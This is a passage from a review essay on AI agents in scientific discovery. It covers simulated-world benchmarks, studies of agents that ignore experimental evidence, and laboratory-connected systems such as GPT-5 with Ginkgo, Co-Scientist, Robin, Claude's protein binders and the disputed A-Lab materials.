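d*x*/d*t* = 0.356*x*/(0.947 + *x*) + *x*(*r* − 1.239)

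d*z*/d*t* = *z*(*s* − 0.372 − 0.141*z*²)

d*r*/d*t* = 0.080*u* − (0.130 + 0.012*x* + 0.009*z*)*r*

d*s*/d*t* = 0.028*u* − (0.199 + 0.012*x* + 0.009*z*)*s*

Here *x* and *z* are the populations, *r* and *s* are the stores, and *u* is the flow of nutrients. The last two lines wrongly have both populations eating from both stores, but the program still passed, with an error of 0.091. Across the benchmark, 230 final programs passed, and only six of them had the same terms as the true equations. An agent can therefore predict a world well enough to solve it while being partly wrong about how it works.

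DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a cheaper model, failed in a different ecology world, where a third signal repeated the second population after a delay. The model used all its hidden quantities to reproduce this copy and never proposed a store of food. Revising its equations cut their error in fitting the same eight runs by 76 per cent from the first version to the last, but raised their error on the hidden tests from 0.29 to 126.

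The revision had removed a term that kept the second population, *b*, in check. At the lowest flow of nutrients, the new equation was

d*b*/d*t* = −0.427*b* + 0.441*b*².

Under this equation, a population of 0.5 shrinks, but a population of 1 grows without limit. The switch from shrinking to growing happens at about 0.97, and none of the simulations DeepSeek ran at that setting reached that level. One more run from a larger starting population might have revealed the mistake.

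### Whether the failed agents lacked data

Nine models attempted all 80 worlds. Astra solved 48, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 solved 38, and the other seven solved between 17 and 24. On the 64 worlds without built-in randomness, Astra solved 39, while standard equation-finding programs together solved only 6 using the experiments Astra had run. All nine models had access to the same kinds of feedback, so access alone can't explain why Astra solved 48 worlds and the weakest model solved 17.

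An agent can fail because it ran uninformative experiments or because it never came up with suitable equations. To separate these causes, Ji and colleagues gave the fitter the true equations and had it estimate the coefficients from the data in each of the 490 failed attempts. They also swapped equations and data between Astra and the agents that failed in worlds Astra had solved.

| Equations | Data | Passed the hidden tests |
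|---|---|---|
| True | Failing agent's | 268 of 490 |
| True, with the fitter starting from the true coefficients | Failing agent's | A further 180 |
| Astra's | Failing agent's | 193 of 210 |
| Failing agent's | Astra's | 11 of 197 |

In 268 cases, the agent already had enough data for the right equations to predict the hidden tests. In the further 180, the data were good enough, but the fitter's random starting points led to poor coefficients. An agent that proposed the true equations in one of those cases might have seen a bad fit and dropped them. This probably doesn't explain many failures, because the true equations needed the same help in 37 per cent of the successful attempts.

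A more serious limit of the test is that data sufficient to fit the right equations may not be sufficient to suggest them. The swap doesn't remove this doubt, because the failing agents never got to think about Astra's data. The fitter only recalculated the coefficients of equations the agents had already written.

Ji and colleagues partly answered this objection by rerunning 18 worlds with every hidden quantity recorded. Four of the models tried these worlds again and succeeded in 17 of 72 attempts, up from 8 when the quantities were hidden, though most still failed. Astra and DeepSeek both worked out all sixteen links in a network of twelve parts. Astra guessed that the influence of one part on another levels off as the difference between them grows, and passed with an error of 0.094. DeepSeek assumed the influence was linear, and its error was 0.97.

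Most of these failures therefore seem to come from abduction, the step of proposing an explanation, and fewer from a shortage of measurements. Agents also did better when they started with a relevant idea. Ji and colleagues built pairs of worlds that shared one mechanism. Agents that already had a correct program for one world solved the other in 15 of 42 attempts, compared with 5 of 64 for agents without one. In a matching world that lacked the shared mechanism, having a correct program made little difference. Published science may help a text-trained model in the same way, by giving it mechanisms to try.

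### Choosing experiments on a small budget

*SCIGAME* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that chose their own experiments with the same agents working from data somebody else had chosen, which Ji and colleagues didn't do. The team collected 44 laws, 20 from the history of science and 24 from papers published between April and September 2026. They also made an altered version of each law, for example by changing an exponent. They tested each model on the laws with no observations, with a preset batch, and with the freedom to choose observations step by step.

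The strongest models did better when they chose their own observations. On altered versions of the recent laws, Astra found the exact formula in 7 of 72 attempts (9.7 per cent) with four preset observations and in 12 of 72 (16.7 per cent) when it chose its own, with no preset limit on their number. That difference could be luck. Predictions for new cases give firmer evidence. On a scale where 1 is perfect, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 0.48 to 0.79 when it chose its own observations, but the weaker GPT-5.6 Terra's fell from 0.43 to 0.06.

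With only eight observations, agents did worse when they chose their own experiments. By a looser standard that requires accurate predictions but not the exact formula, Astra succeeded in 65.3 per cent of attempts with eight preset observations and in 30.6 per cent within eight steps when it chose the experiments itself. The comparison puts agents that chose at a disadvantage, because any agent still experimenting after the eighth step counted as unsuccessful, while an agent given preset observations had to answer with what it had.

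Even so, the result is a useful correction to the calculation in which a learner found a threshold by repeated halving, because that learner knew from the start that there was a single threshold to find. Agents facing an unknown law almost never succeeded in their first two steps, and improved mainly after the fourth. When Zhao and colleagues instead gave Astra the original and altered formulas and asked which one applied, it was right over 95 per cent of the time after one step, so the slow part was coming up with possible explanations.

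The models also seem to have favoured the published laws because they knew the literature. Given four preset observations, Astra recovered the exact formula for 66.7 per cent of the historical laws in their true form, but for none of the altered ones. The altered laws may also have been harder to recover because some of their formulas are more complicated. Measurement noise, which the simulations left out, would make experiments harder to choose and interpret.

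### Results that agents collect and don't use

An agent can also run an experiment and then ignore the result. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) looked for this in more than 25,000 runs across eight kinds of task, most of them in chemistry and materials science. In one task, the agent had to identify the ions in an unknown solution by running simulated reactions on a limited sample. They tested three models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, each with two different sets of surrounding software.

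To study the agents' reasoning, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 label each step in the agents' records by what it did, such as stating a hypothesis, testing it, collecting evidence, judging the evidence, updating a belief or committing to an answer. The labelling program then linked each step to the earlier steps it relied on. Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* reports 619 labelled records.

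In 68 per cent of the records, the agent collected at least one result and never used it. In 53 per cent it stated a hypothesis without designing a test for it, and in 71 per cent it never updated a belief. In 26 per cent it revised a belief because a result contradicted it. Agents very rarely used several independent tests to check one hypothesis.

The 26 per cent is a share of all records, which may include some where the agent never met a result that contradicted it. Unused results were more common in routine procedures (82 per cent) than in tasks that required forming hypotheses (60 per cent), and a routine step can produce output that nobody needs. One of the models under test did the labelling, and no human scientists did the same tasks for comparison. All three models were at least several months old when the study appeared in April 2026.

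To help the agents, Ríos-García and colleagues gave them part of the record from an earlier, successful run. One or two successful steps improved performance on routine tasks, but on harder tasks the agents improved only when they received nearly the whole solution. The choice of surrounding software also made little difference, so the researchers concluded that developers would have to train reasoning directly.

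Some evidence suggests that software can at least make agents state their beliefs. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) describes a protocol in which an agent gives each hypothesis a probability and ties every change in that probability to specific evidence. An agent that only planned its work never stated a belief and then updated it, while an agent following the protocol did. But an agent can record an update carefully and still update in the wrong direction.

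*Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) later found a similar weakness without relying on labelled reasoning. It gave agents biological data to analyse, then removed or reversed the evidence for the correct answer. Claude-based agents often noticed the change but kept their original answer, and they still earned 77 per cent of the benchmark's credit when the evidence was removed. Shuffling the data without changing its meaning altered their answers no more often than running the agents again, so carelessness with the data probably doesn't explain this. The agents may have relied on what they had read about the genes. The main Claude results cover only 22 tasks, each run three times.

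### Training on simulated worlds

In all these experiments, the agents could learn only within a single attempt, because their weights stayed fixed. Silver and Sutton could reasonably answer that AlphaGo Zero also played badly before training. An agent might learn to propose better hypotheses if developers rewarded it for success in thousands of invented worlds.

Bisht and colleagues recommend something similar. They point out that scientists already have detailed simulators of molecules and moving bodies, which could check a model's answers during training and supply the failures that journals leave out. They did not test the idea, but cite Prabhudesai and colleagues, who trained a model on simulated physics and improved its results on International Physics Olympiad problems. Those problems require applying known physics, so the gain is only indirect evidence about discovery.

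Lorup built Openhagen Worlds partly to train small models. It has 27 kinds of generated puzzles and simulated laboratories, with 178 levels of difficulty. In an easy level, one of 32 samples is contaminated, and the agent has five tests, each of which shows whether a group of samples it chooses includes the contaminated one. Since 2⁵ = 32, the agent has to halve the possibilities with every test to be sure of finding it.

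A reward is useful for training only if guessing doesn't earn it. Lorup therefore tested each level by running scripted players on 64 practice puzzles. He kept a level only if an expert script solved at least 75 per cent, a plausible script that skipped the reasoning solved at most 25 per cent, and each known shortcut solved at most 35 per cent.

Another of Lorup's scripts ran every allowed experiment in a fixed order and left the analysis to the expert script. Together they solved 98 to 100 per cent of the puzzles about telling rival mechanisms apart, but only 2 to 28 per cent of those about finding a hidden rule for number triples. Choosing experiments well matters much more for some problems than for others, which may partly explain why studies of different simulated worlds have reached different conclusions about its value.

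Lorup then trained a nine-billion-parameter model, mostly on its own successful attempts. Its success rate on the kinds of puzzle it had trained on rose from 9.0 to 14.8 per cent, partly because it learned to format its commands correctly. In a separate study, he used reinforcement learning on two other kinds of simulated laboratory task. On new examples of one kind, which involved replication, the same model improved from 22.1 to 72.1 per cent. The much stronger DeepSeek V4.1 Flash reached at most 44.6 per cent under the same limits on output length.

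That is a large gain, but it comes from a single training run on a narrow task. On a broader test of laboratory data analysis, with more room to reason, DeepSeek scored 84.9 per cent and the trained model 60.5 per cent. The expert scripts in the main collection also track every explanation that still fits the evidence, so somebody must define the possible explanations beforehand. Training there probably teaches a model to choose among explanations better than to invent them, and the agents in Unsatz failed at inventing them.

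### What the authors of a simulator leave out

Ji and colleagues wrote their worlds in the same small language that the agents used for their guesses, so an agent could always express the right answer, which a chemist can't count on. The language has no spatial derivatives above the second order, so agents couldn't submit the Korteweg–de Vries equation, and no world could be built directly from it. That equation describes solitary waves in shallow water.

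Zahavy's simulated lift would have a similar gap if its builders knew only the physics of 1907. Bisht and colleagues give a present-day example from the search for solid materials that could carry ions in batteries. A simulation that leaves out the resistance where crystal grains meet may predict that a material conducts well. An agent rewarded by that simulation would learn to favour materials that fail in a real battery.

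A simulator can yield discoveries its designers didn't expect, because people seldom know all the consequences of the rules they write down. The strength of move 37 followed from the rules of Go before anyone played it. A model that searches an accurate simulation of known physics might similarly find a useful molecule or an unknown effect. It would be working out what accepted theory implies, as a mathematician does with axioms. Finding out that the theory is wrong would take measurements from outside the simulator, which is why some researchers have connected agents to real laboratories.

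### What would settle the point

Researchers could use Ji and colleagues' worlds to test directly whether agents lack data or ideas. They could take the worlds that Astra solved and a weaker agent didn't, and run fresh copies of the weaker agent on them under three conditions. One copy would receive all of Astra's experiments and no other help. Another would run its own experiments but receive ten sets of equations, one of them correct, with the coefficients blank. A third would try again without help, to show how much a second attempt improves results. If the copy with the equations solved most of the worlds and the copy with Astra's data did no better than the third, the weaker agent would have lacked the right hypothesis rather than the data.

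To test the effect of training, developers could use reinforcement learning to train the model on worlds from 15 of the 20 kinds of system, and test it on the other five. They could also test it on a few physical systems that were not simulated in training, such as electronic circuits with hidden components or tanks of reacting chemicals. Improvement on only the 15 familiar kinds would suggest that the model had learned their typical equations. If it also improved on the unfamiliar kinds and the physical systems, it would have learned something more general about proposing explanations, and lack of feedback during training would have been a large part of what had limited it.

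## What agents connected to real laboratories have found

Since 2023, several groups have connected AI systems to real furnaces, pipetting robots and contract laboratories, where a result can contradict accepted theory. Most of these systems have improved a measure that people had chosen in advance, such as the cost of making a protein. Few have found something nobody was looking for, as Warren and Marshall did with the stomach bacterium Helicobacter pylori.

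### GPT-5 and the price of a protein

Biologists can make a protein without living cells. They mix DNA that encodes the protein with lysate, the contents of broken-open bacteria, and add salts, sugars, amino acids and a source of energy. Smith, Wong and colleagues, in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, describe how OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks set GPT-5 to make a standard fluorescent protein this way as cheaply as possible. Each round had four steps:

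1. GPT-5 designed plates of 78 mixtures, with four copies of each mixture.
2. Software rejected any design that the robots couldn't carry out.
3. Robots in Ginkgo's Boston laboratory combined the ingredients, usually kept the plates at 30 °C for about 20 hours, and measured how brightly they glowed.
4. The yields went back to GPT-5, which wrote notes on them and designed the next plates.

Ginkgo's staff wrote the robots' instructions and loaded the ingredients. The system tested about 36,000 mixtures in six rounds over six months and brought the cost down to $422 a gram. Michael Jewett, whose laboratory at Stanford set the previous record of $698, told Scientific American that the result was "a pretty big deal".

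The cost per gram is the price of a litre of the mixture divided by the grams of protein it makes. For the record recipe that is $1,676/2.4, or $698. For GPT-5's best recipe it is about $1,283/3.04, or $422, so the cheaper mixture and the higher yield contributed about equally to the lower cost.

Lysate and DNA made up over 90 per cent of the record recipe's cost. Ginkgo's protocol fixed both at lower amounts for every reaction (25 per cent lysate by volume instead of 30, and 5 nanomoles of DNA per litre instead of 8.7). GPT-5 chose only the other ingredients, and found mixtures that still made plenty of protein with less lysate and DNA. By a rough calculation from the published prices, about $330 of the $390 saved on each litre came from using less of those two ingredients.

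The biggest improvement came in the fourth round. Ginkgo's staff had just switched to a different DNA design and improved the lysate, and the researchers also gave GPT-5 a computer, internet access, fuller data on each plate and the preprint describing Jewett's recipe, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from GPT-5 using its own earlier results. The team also did not run a standard optimisation program on the same ingredients for comparison.

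There is better evidence that GPT-5 could reason from what it had read. Before it saw the preprint, it suggested several of the ingredients that made Jewett's recipe cheap, including ribose and simpler building blocks for RNA. The team retested the best recipes in tubes, but compared them with figures Jewett's group had published, not with a fresh batch of his recipe. OpenAI acknowledges in *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) that it has shown the improvement for only one protein. When Smith and colleagues tried one of the top recipes on twelve other proteins, six appeared in visible amounts.

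### Crystals at the first attempt

In August, Schmidgall, Zhu and colleagues (2026) reported in *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini in the Real-World* on Co-Scientist, a group of agents built on Google's Gemini models. In one experiment, the goal was to grow one-molecule-thick layers of three semiconductors (molybdenum disulphide, molybdenum diselenide and tungsten disulphide), all of which other laboratories had grown many times. The crystals form from hot vapour, and a recipe that works in one furnace often fails in another. Gemini 3 Deep Think adapted the recipes to Google's equipment in minutes, and all three crystals grew on the first attempt.

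TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, adds that people still loaded the samples by hand and that the crystals were smaller and less uniform than those from a fully tuned recipe. Samuel Schmidgall said he did not know whether the recipes would work in other laboratories. The experiment produced no new material, but it supports the view that reasoning over existing evidence can be enough. It also suggests that a protocol's unrecorded details are less of an obstacle where many laboratories have published recipes.

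In the second, harder experiment, Co-Scientist had to find a safer way to make MXenes, layered materials that chemists usually make with hazardous etching chemicals. After 25 rounds of human feedback, the furnace produced a layered material that resembles an MXene, but nobody has yet confirmed how its atoms are arranged.

Schmidgall and colleagues also had Co-Scientist predict the patterns that engineered bacteria form as they spread at different doses of a chemical. Using only a few images, the system made predictions that matched the biologists' unpublished measurements. The model could not have read them, so this was a fair test of prediction without experiments.

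### A failed prediction about yeast

An experiment at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden led a system to a question it hadn't started with. According to The Brighter Side of News' *Scientists build an AI that can propose experiments*, a logic program searched about 60,000 recorded facts about brewer's yeast. The program's rules, combined with measurements of the chemicals inside the cells, yielded 1,933 hypotheses. The researchers tested only some of these, which concerned five amino acids. A language model designed the experiments and translated them into instructions, and robots grew the yeast under different kinds of chemical stress.

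The system had predicted that the amino acid glutamate would protect yeast from formic acid, but the results did not support the mechanism it had proposed. The researchers fed the new measurements back in, and a statistical program ranked compounds that might better explain resistance. It identified aminoadipate, which yeast makes while producing the amino acid lysine. The system then tested aminoadipate, and the yeast grew about 7 per cent better for each extra millimole per litre. The researchers say nobody had shown this effect before.

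The finding is small, but it came from a result that contradicted a prediction. The system also saved experiments by keeping negative results. When it proposed that proline protects yeast from formic acid, its database already held measurements that counted against the idea, because proline had served as a control in an earlier run. The language model contributed less than the logic and statistics, so the study is better evidence for closed loops than for text-trained models. Ross King, the senior researcher, had already shown in 2009 that a robot called Adam could propose and test new hypotheses about yeast genes without a language model.

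### A drug for the eye, and three smaller cases

FutureHouse, a non-profit laboratory in San Francisco, announced a system called Robin in May 2025. Robin's language-model agents searched the literature on dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness, and proposed treating it by helping cells at the back of the eye clear away waste. The agents chose drugs to test, and human scientists ran the experiments. Robin analysed the results and chose another batch, which included ripasudil, a drug Japanese doctors already prescribed for glaucoma. Ripasudil made the cells clear more waste. Robin also proposed measuring gene activity in treated cells, and the measurements pointed to a gene that helps cells get rid of fats.

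FutureHouse says nobody had proposed ripasudil for this disease. Biologists had already used related drugs to grow the same type of cell, so the idea was closer to existing work than the announcement suggests. The evidence comes from cells in a dish, and only a trial can show whether the drug helps patients.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *An AI-native experimental laboratory for autonomous biomolecular engineering*, describe a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University that seems to be an early version of a system called AutoDNA. It plans and runs procedures such as copying and sequencing DNA, and it adjusted them until they matched the best results human scientists had achieved. This is a useful engineering result but not a new finding about DNA.

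Two groups asked their agents to map how a physical system behaves instead of maximising a result. Takahara, Nishio and colleagues (2026), in *Hypothesis-Driven Autonomous Materials Synthesis with Multimodal LLM Agents*, had agents grow thin films of lithium cobalt oxide, a common battery material, and keep a written account of how the process works. In 18 experiments, the agents found that crystals form only above a sharp temperature threshold and grow best between 650 and 690 °C. Bauer, Whalen and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Quantum Transport Measurements of 2D Semiconductors by an AI Agent*, let an agent measure small electronic devices for up to six days at a time. It determined an energy that depends on the electrons' spin and mapped the states electrons form in a two-layer device. In both studies, the researchers chose what to look for but did not tell the agents what they would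 find.

### Proteins that Claude designed in one round

In the largest independently measured case, the model got no laboratory feedback. In *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026), two of Anthropic's models designed small proteins to stick to 16 target proteins, an early step in making some drugs. People chose the targets. Claude picked where on each target the designed proteins should stick, ran open-source design programs, ranked the candidates and delivered 30 designs per target after 24 to 48 hours.

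Two contract laboratories then made and tested the proteins without knowing which model had designed them or how it had ranked them. One target clumped and gave no usable results. Of the 1,320 designs for the other fifteen targets, 354 (27 per cent) bound. Of the designs that Claude ranked first, 49 per cent bound. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) gives 10 to 15 per cent as the field's typical success rate. On a target called RBX1, 28 of Claude's 90 designs bound, compared with 9 of 245 in an open competition. On another target, a bacterial protein that has little for a binder to attach to, none of the 90 designs bound.

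The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* notes that Anthropic reported the results itself and no outside reviewers had examined them. The outside measurements still make this one of the best-checked cases, but nobody has determined the structure of any design bound to its target, so we don't know whether the designs bind where Claude intended.

Claude succeeded without trial and error in the laboratory because it had other sources of evidence. The programs that scored its designs had learned from recorded protein structures, as AlphaFold did. Its instructions were about 16,000 words long, and about a third of them explained what an expert designer knows. The rest covered matters such as managing the computing budget, and Anthropic's staff had rewritten those parts over a series of test runs. So people had used feedback to learn how to run a campaign, although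 Claude got no feedback on which proteins bind.

Other companies have had similar successes. Latent Labs' *Latent-Y* (2026) describes an agent whose designs bound six of nine targets in laboratory tests. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the newer Claude Mythos 5.1 reached a hit rate of nearly 50 per cent on 12 targets, although the two sets of targets may not be equally hard.

### The A-Lab's 41 materials

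In November 2023 Nathan Szymanski, Gerbrand Ceder and colleagues in Berkeley, California, reported in *Nature* that their robotic laboratory, the A-Lab, had made 41 new materials in 17 days. They started with 58 target compounds that calculations predicted to be stable. A program trained on published recipes proposed ingredients and temperatures. Robots mixed and heated the powders and took X-ray patterns of the products, and another program checked the patterns to see whether the target had formed. If it had not, a third program chose a new recipe. The laboratory tried 355 recipes, and about 37 per cent produced their target.

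Robert Palgrave of University College London objected within days. He, Leslie Schoop of Princeton and others then analyzed every product and concluded, in work published in 2024, that the A-Lab had not discovered any new materials.

One problem was that the program that analyzed the X-ray patterns often fitted them badly. Another was disorder in the crystals. The calculations might predict a crystal in which two metals occupy separate positions in a regular pattern, but in the furnace the metals may instead share the same positions at random, forming a compound that chemists have known for decades. The regular pattern should add some weak lines to the X-ray measurement, so a chemist would look for those lines before claiming the new structure. The critics thought about two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably known compounds of this disordered kind.

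Ceder replied that a person could analyse the patterns better than the software had, but that the team had aimed to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. Sisson (2026), in *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7*, reports that *Nature* later corrected the paper. The laboratory is still running and now works about 100 times as fast as a human researcher. A graduate student may get an alert at night when a sample spills.

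The A-Lab had plenty of feedback, but the feedback was unreliable. When the program wrongly reported a success, the system counted the target as made and stopped trying recipes for it. Outside chemists found the mistake because the team had published its X-ray data. There is no equivalent of Lean's kernel for deciding whether a powder is a new material.

### Claude and the Copenhagen enzyme system

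Anthropic's next claim in biology led to a dispute over credit. On 23 September 2026, Reuters reported that the company said Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. The New York Times reported in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* that a group in Copenhagen said it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude.

Both accounts could be true, since a model can help with work that others began, but they support different conclusions about what the model can do. If Claude had the group's findings when it made its contribution, it was reasoning from laboratory results that people had spent years collecting. That would be useful, but it would be little evidence that a text-trained model can find such a system by itself. The evidence would be much stronger if Claude had reached the central idea before it saw the findings.

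Other laboratories can test whether the enzymes work as claimed, but those tests won't show who had the idea. To establish that, someone independent would need the dated record of what the Copenhagen researchers gave Claude and what it wrote back. The dispute between OpenAI and Buckmaster raised a similar problem, because in both cases the company that made the claim also runs the service through which the researchers shared their work.

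### Improving a number and noticing something new

| System | Who chose the experiments | Who ran them | Rounds | Result | New? | Who checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 and Ginkgo | GPT-5 | Robots, loaded by staff | 6 | Protein 40% cheaper per gram | New recipes | The same team |
| Co-Scientist, semiconductors | Gemini | Furnace, loaded by hand | 1 | Three single-layer crystals | No | The same team |
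| Co-Scientist, MXene | Co-Scientist, with human feedback | Semi-automated furnace | 25 | A layered material | Unconfirmed | The same team |
| Chalmers | Software, from topics people chose | Robots, with people moving plates | At least 2 | Aminoadipate protects yeast from formic acid | Yes, according to the team | The same team |
| Robin | Robin | People | 2 | Ripasudil helps eye cells clear waste | New use for a known drug | The same team |
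| Shanghai laboratory | AI system | Robots | Repeated | DNA procedures as good as people's | No | The same team |
| Takahara and colleagues | Language-model agents | Automated equipment | 18 experiments | Temperature threshold for a battery material | Reported as a finding | The same team |
| Bauer and colleagues | AI agent | Automated instruments | Runs of up to 6 days | Energy measurement and map of electron states | New measurements | The same team |
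| Claude's proteins | Claude | Two contract laboratories | 1 | 354 of 1,320 designs bound | New proteins | The contract laboratories |
| A-Lab | Software | Robots | 355 recipes | 41 materials claimed | Disputed | Outside chemists, who rejected the claim |

GPT-5 was lowering the cost of a protein, the Shanghai laboratory was improving the performance of a procedure, and Claude was increasing the strength of a bond. Their results can be new and valuable, and Claude's proteins are discoveries in the same sense as AlphaFold's predictions. But all three were improving known quantities, and people had decided in advance what would count as success.

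That choice limits what an agent can notice. For the first three rounds, GPT-5 received little except the yield of each mixture, so a mixture that made the protein fold in an interesting way would have appeared only as a low number. Takahara and colleagues similarly criticize most self-driving laboratories for reducing their measurements to a few scores without explaining why a sample turned out well.

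The yeast finding comes closest to an unexpected phenomenon, since the system reached it through a failed prediction. Robin's result on gene activity also went beyond its original question. Neither is surprising enough to make biologists rethink a theory, and no case in the table resembles Warren and Marshall's discovery.

### Two hundred mixtures a day

The number of tests may explain some of this. GPT-5 and Ginkgo tested 36,000 mixtures in six months, or about 200 a day. The A-Lab tried about 21 recipes a day. AlphaGo Zero played 1.6 million games a day, about 8,000 times Ginkgo's rate.

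The number of rounds also matters, and GPT-5 had only six in six months. Most plates had to sit for about 20 hours, so GPT-5 could not have had much more than one round a day even if every other step had been instantaneous. Faster robots would let a laboratory test more mixtures at once but would not make the proteins form faster. Claude took at most two days to design its proteins, while testing designs in a laboratory takes weeks.

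Zitnik and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, see testing as the main difference between biology and mathematics. Biological tests are slow and expensive, and each gives only part of the answer, unlike a computer's check of a proof. Zitnik and colleagues think agents will have to learn from sparse, delayed and noisy results over days or months. They also note that accounts of a complete loop, from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis, are still often anecdotal.

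Smith and colleagues' data show how much noise can cost. At first, copies of the same mixture varied by more than 40 per cent. If *s* is that variation and *n* the number of copies of each mixture, the uncertainty in the difference between two mixtures is

*s* × √(2/*n*).

To recognise a 10 per cent improvement with reasonable confidence, the standard error of the difference between two mixtures' averages should be no more than about 5 per cent. With *s*, the standard deviation between copies, at 40 per cent, that takes 128 copies of each mixture. GPT-5 criticised the variation in its notes, and Ginkgo's staff diluted some ingredients and replaced others that were forming solids. The typical variation fell to 17 per cent, at which about 23 copies are enough, but the plates had only four.

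Testing thousands of mixtures partly makes up for this, because each ingredient appears in many of them. In the last round, for example, mixtures with a cheap compound called spermidine made a median of 0.253 grams of protein per litre, and those without it made 0.131. But GPT-5 chose which mixtures got spermidine and may have added it to those that were better for other reasons. Smith and colleagues say the effect needs further experiments. Assigning spermidine at random would have given better evidence of its effect from the same number of plates.

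The small plates that GPT-5 used for screening were also an imperfect guide to the team's reported result, which came from larger tubes where the mixture gets more oxygen. Of the six best recipes, the one that was cheapest in tubes made the least protein in the plates, so an agent that relied only on the plates would have ranked it last.

Cost is another limit. Anthropic allowed $10,000 of computing for each single-target run and $50,000 for each 14-target run, or about $200 per design, not including the cost of making the proteins. Many academic laboratories could afford one or two such runs, but not hundreds.

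### What a laboratory connection adds to a model

An agent connected to a laboratory can get evidence that isn't in any text, but this doesn't usually make it a better scientist. In Smith and colleagues' system, GPT-5 read the results as files before designing the next plates. This didn't require changing its weights, and the researchers describe no retraining. They note that their almost 150,000 data points would be enough for reinforcement learning.

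A file of results is enough for some purposes. GPT-5 could see that phosphate worked best in moderate amounts and design accordingly, and the Chalmers system kept its results in a database that later hypotheses could draw on. But a model that tends to ignore contrary evidence, as agents did in the simulated chemistry tasks, will probably still do so when the evidence comes from real experiments. Adaptyv Bio, one of the laboratories that tested Claude's proteins, expects future systems to design molecules, test them and learn from the data, whereas Claude only designed them in Anthropic's run.

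People also do work that is easy to overlook when describing the loop. They chose every goal in the table. Ginkgo's staff fixed the faulty ingredients, and outside chemists caught the A-Lab's errors.

### How to tell what the feedback contributed

Ginkgo, or a similar laboratory, could run the protein experiment again with the same ingredients and lysate throughout and 10,000 mixtures for each of four methods:

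- a language model that designs all its mixtures at once and sees no results
- the same model working in ten batches, with the results in its context
- the same model working in ten batches, with developers also retraining it on the results after each batch
- a standard optimisation program that has read nothing, also working in ten batches

An independent laboratory would then use the best recipes from each system to make five proteins. If the model given no results did nearly as well as the others, the published record would have been enough for this problem. If the optimisation program matched the language models that were given results, training on text would have added little. If the retrained model clearly did best, that would support Sutton and Javed's view that a learner has to keep changing its weights.

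None of this would show whether an agent can notice something unexpected. To test that, the laboratory could secretly contaminate one supplier's batch of salt with a trace of a metal that speeds up the reaction. It would tell the agents only to reduce the cost, but let them see every measurement and the batch numbers. Using more of the better batch would only be optimising, but an agent that asked why it was better, tested it against another batch and worked out that it contained a metal would be doing what Warren and Marshall did. The researchers would know the right answer, so they could count how often each model found it.
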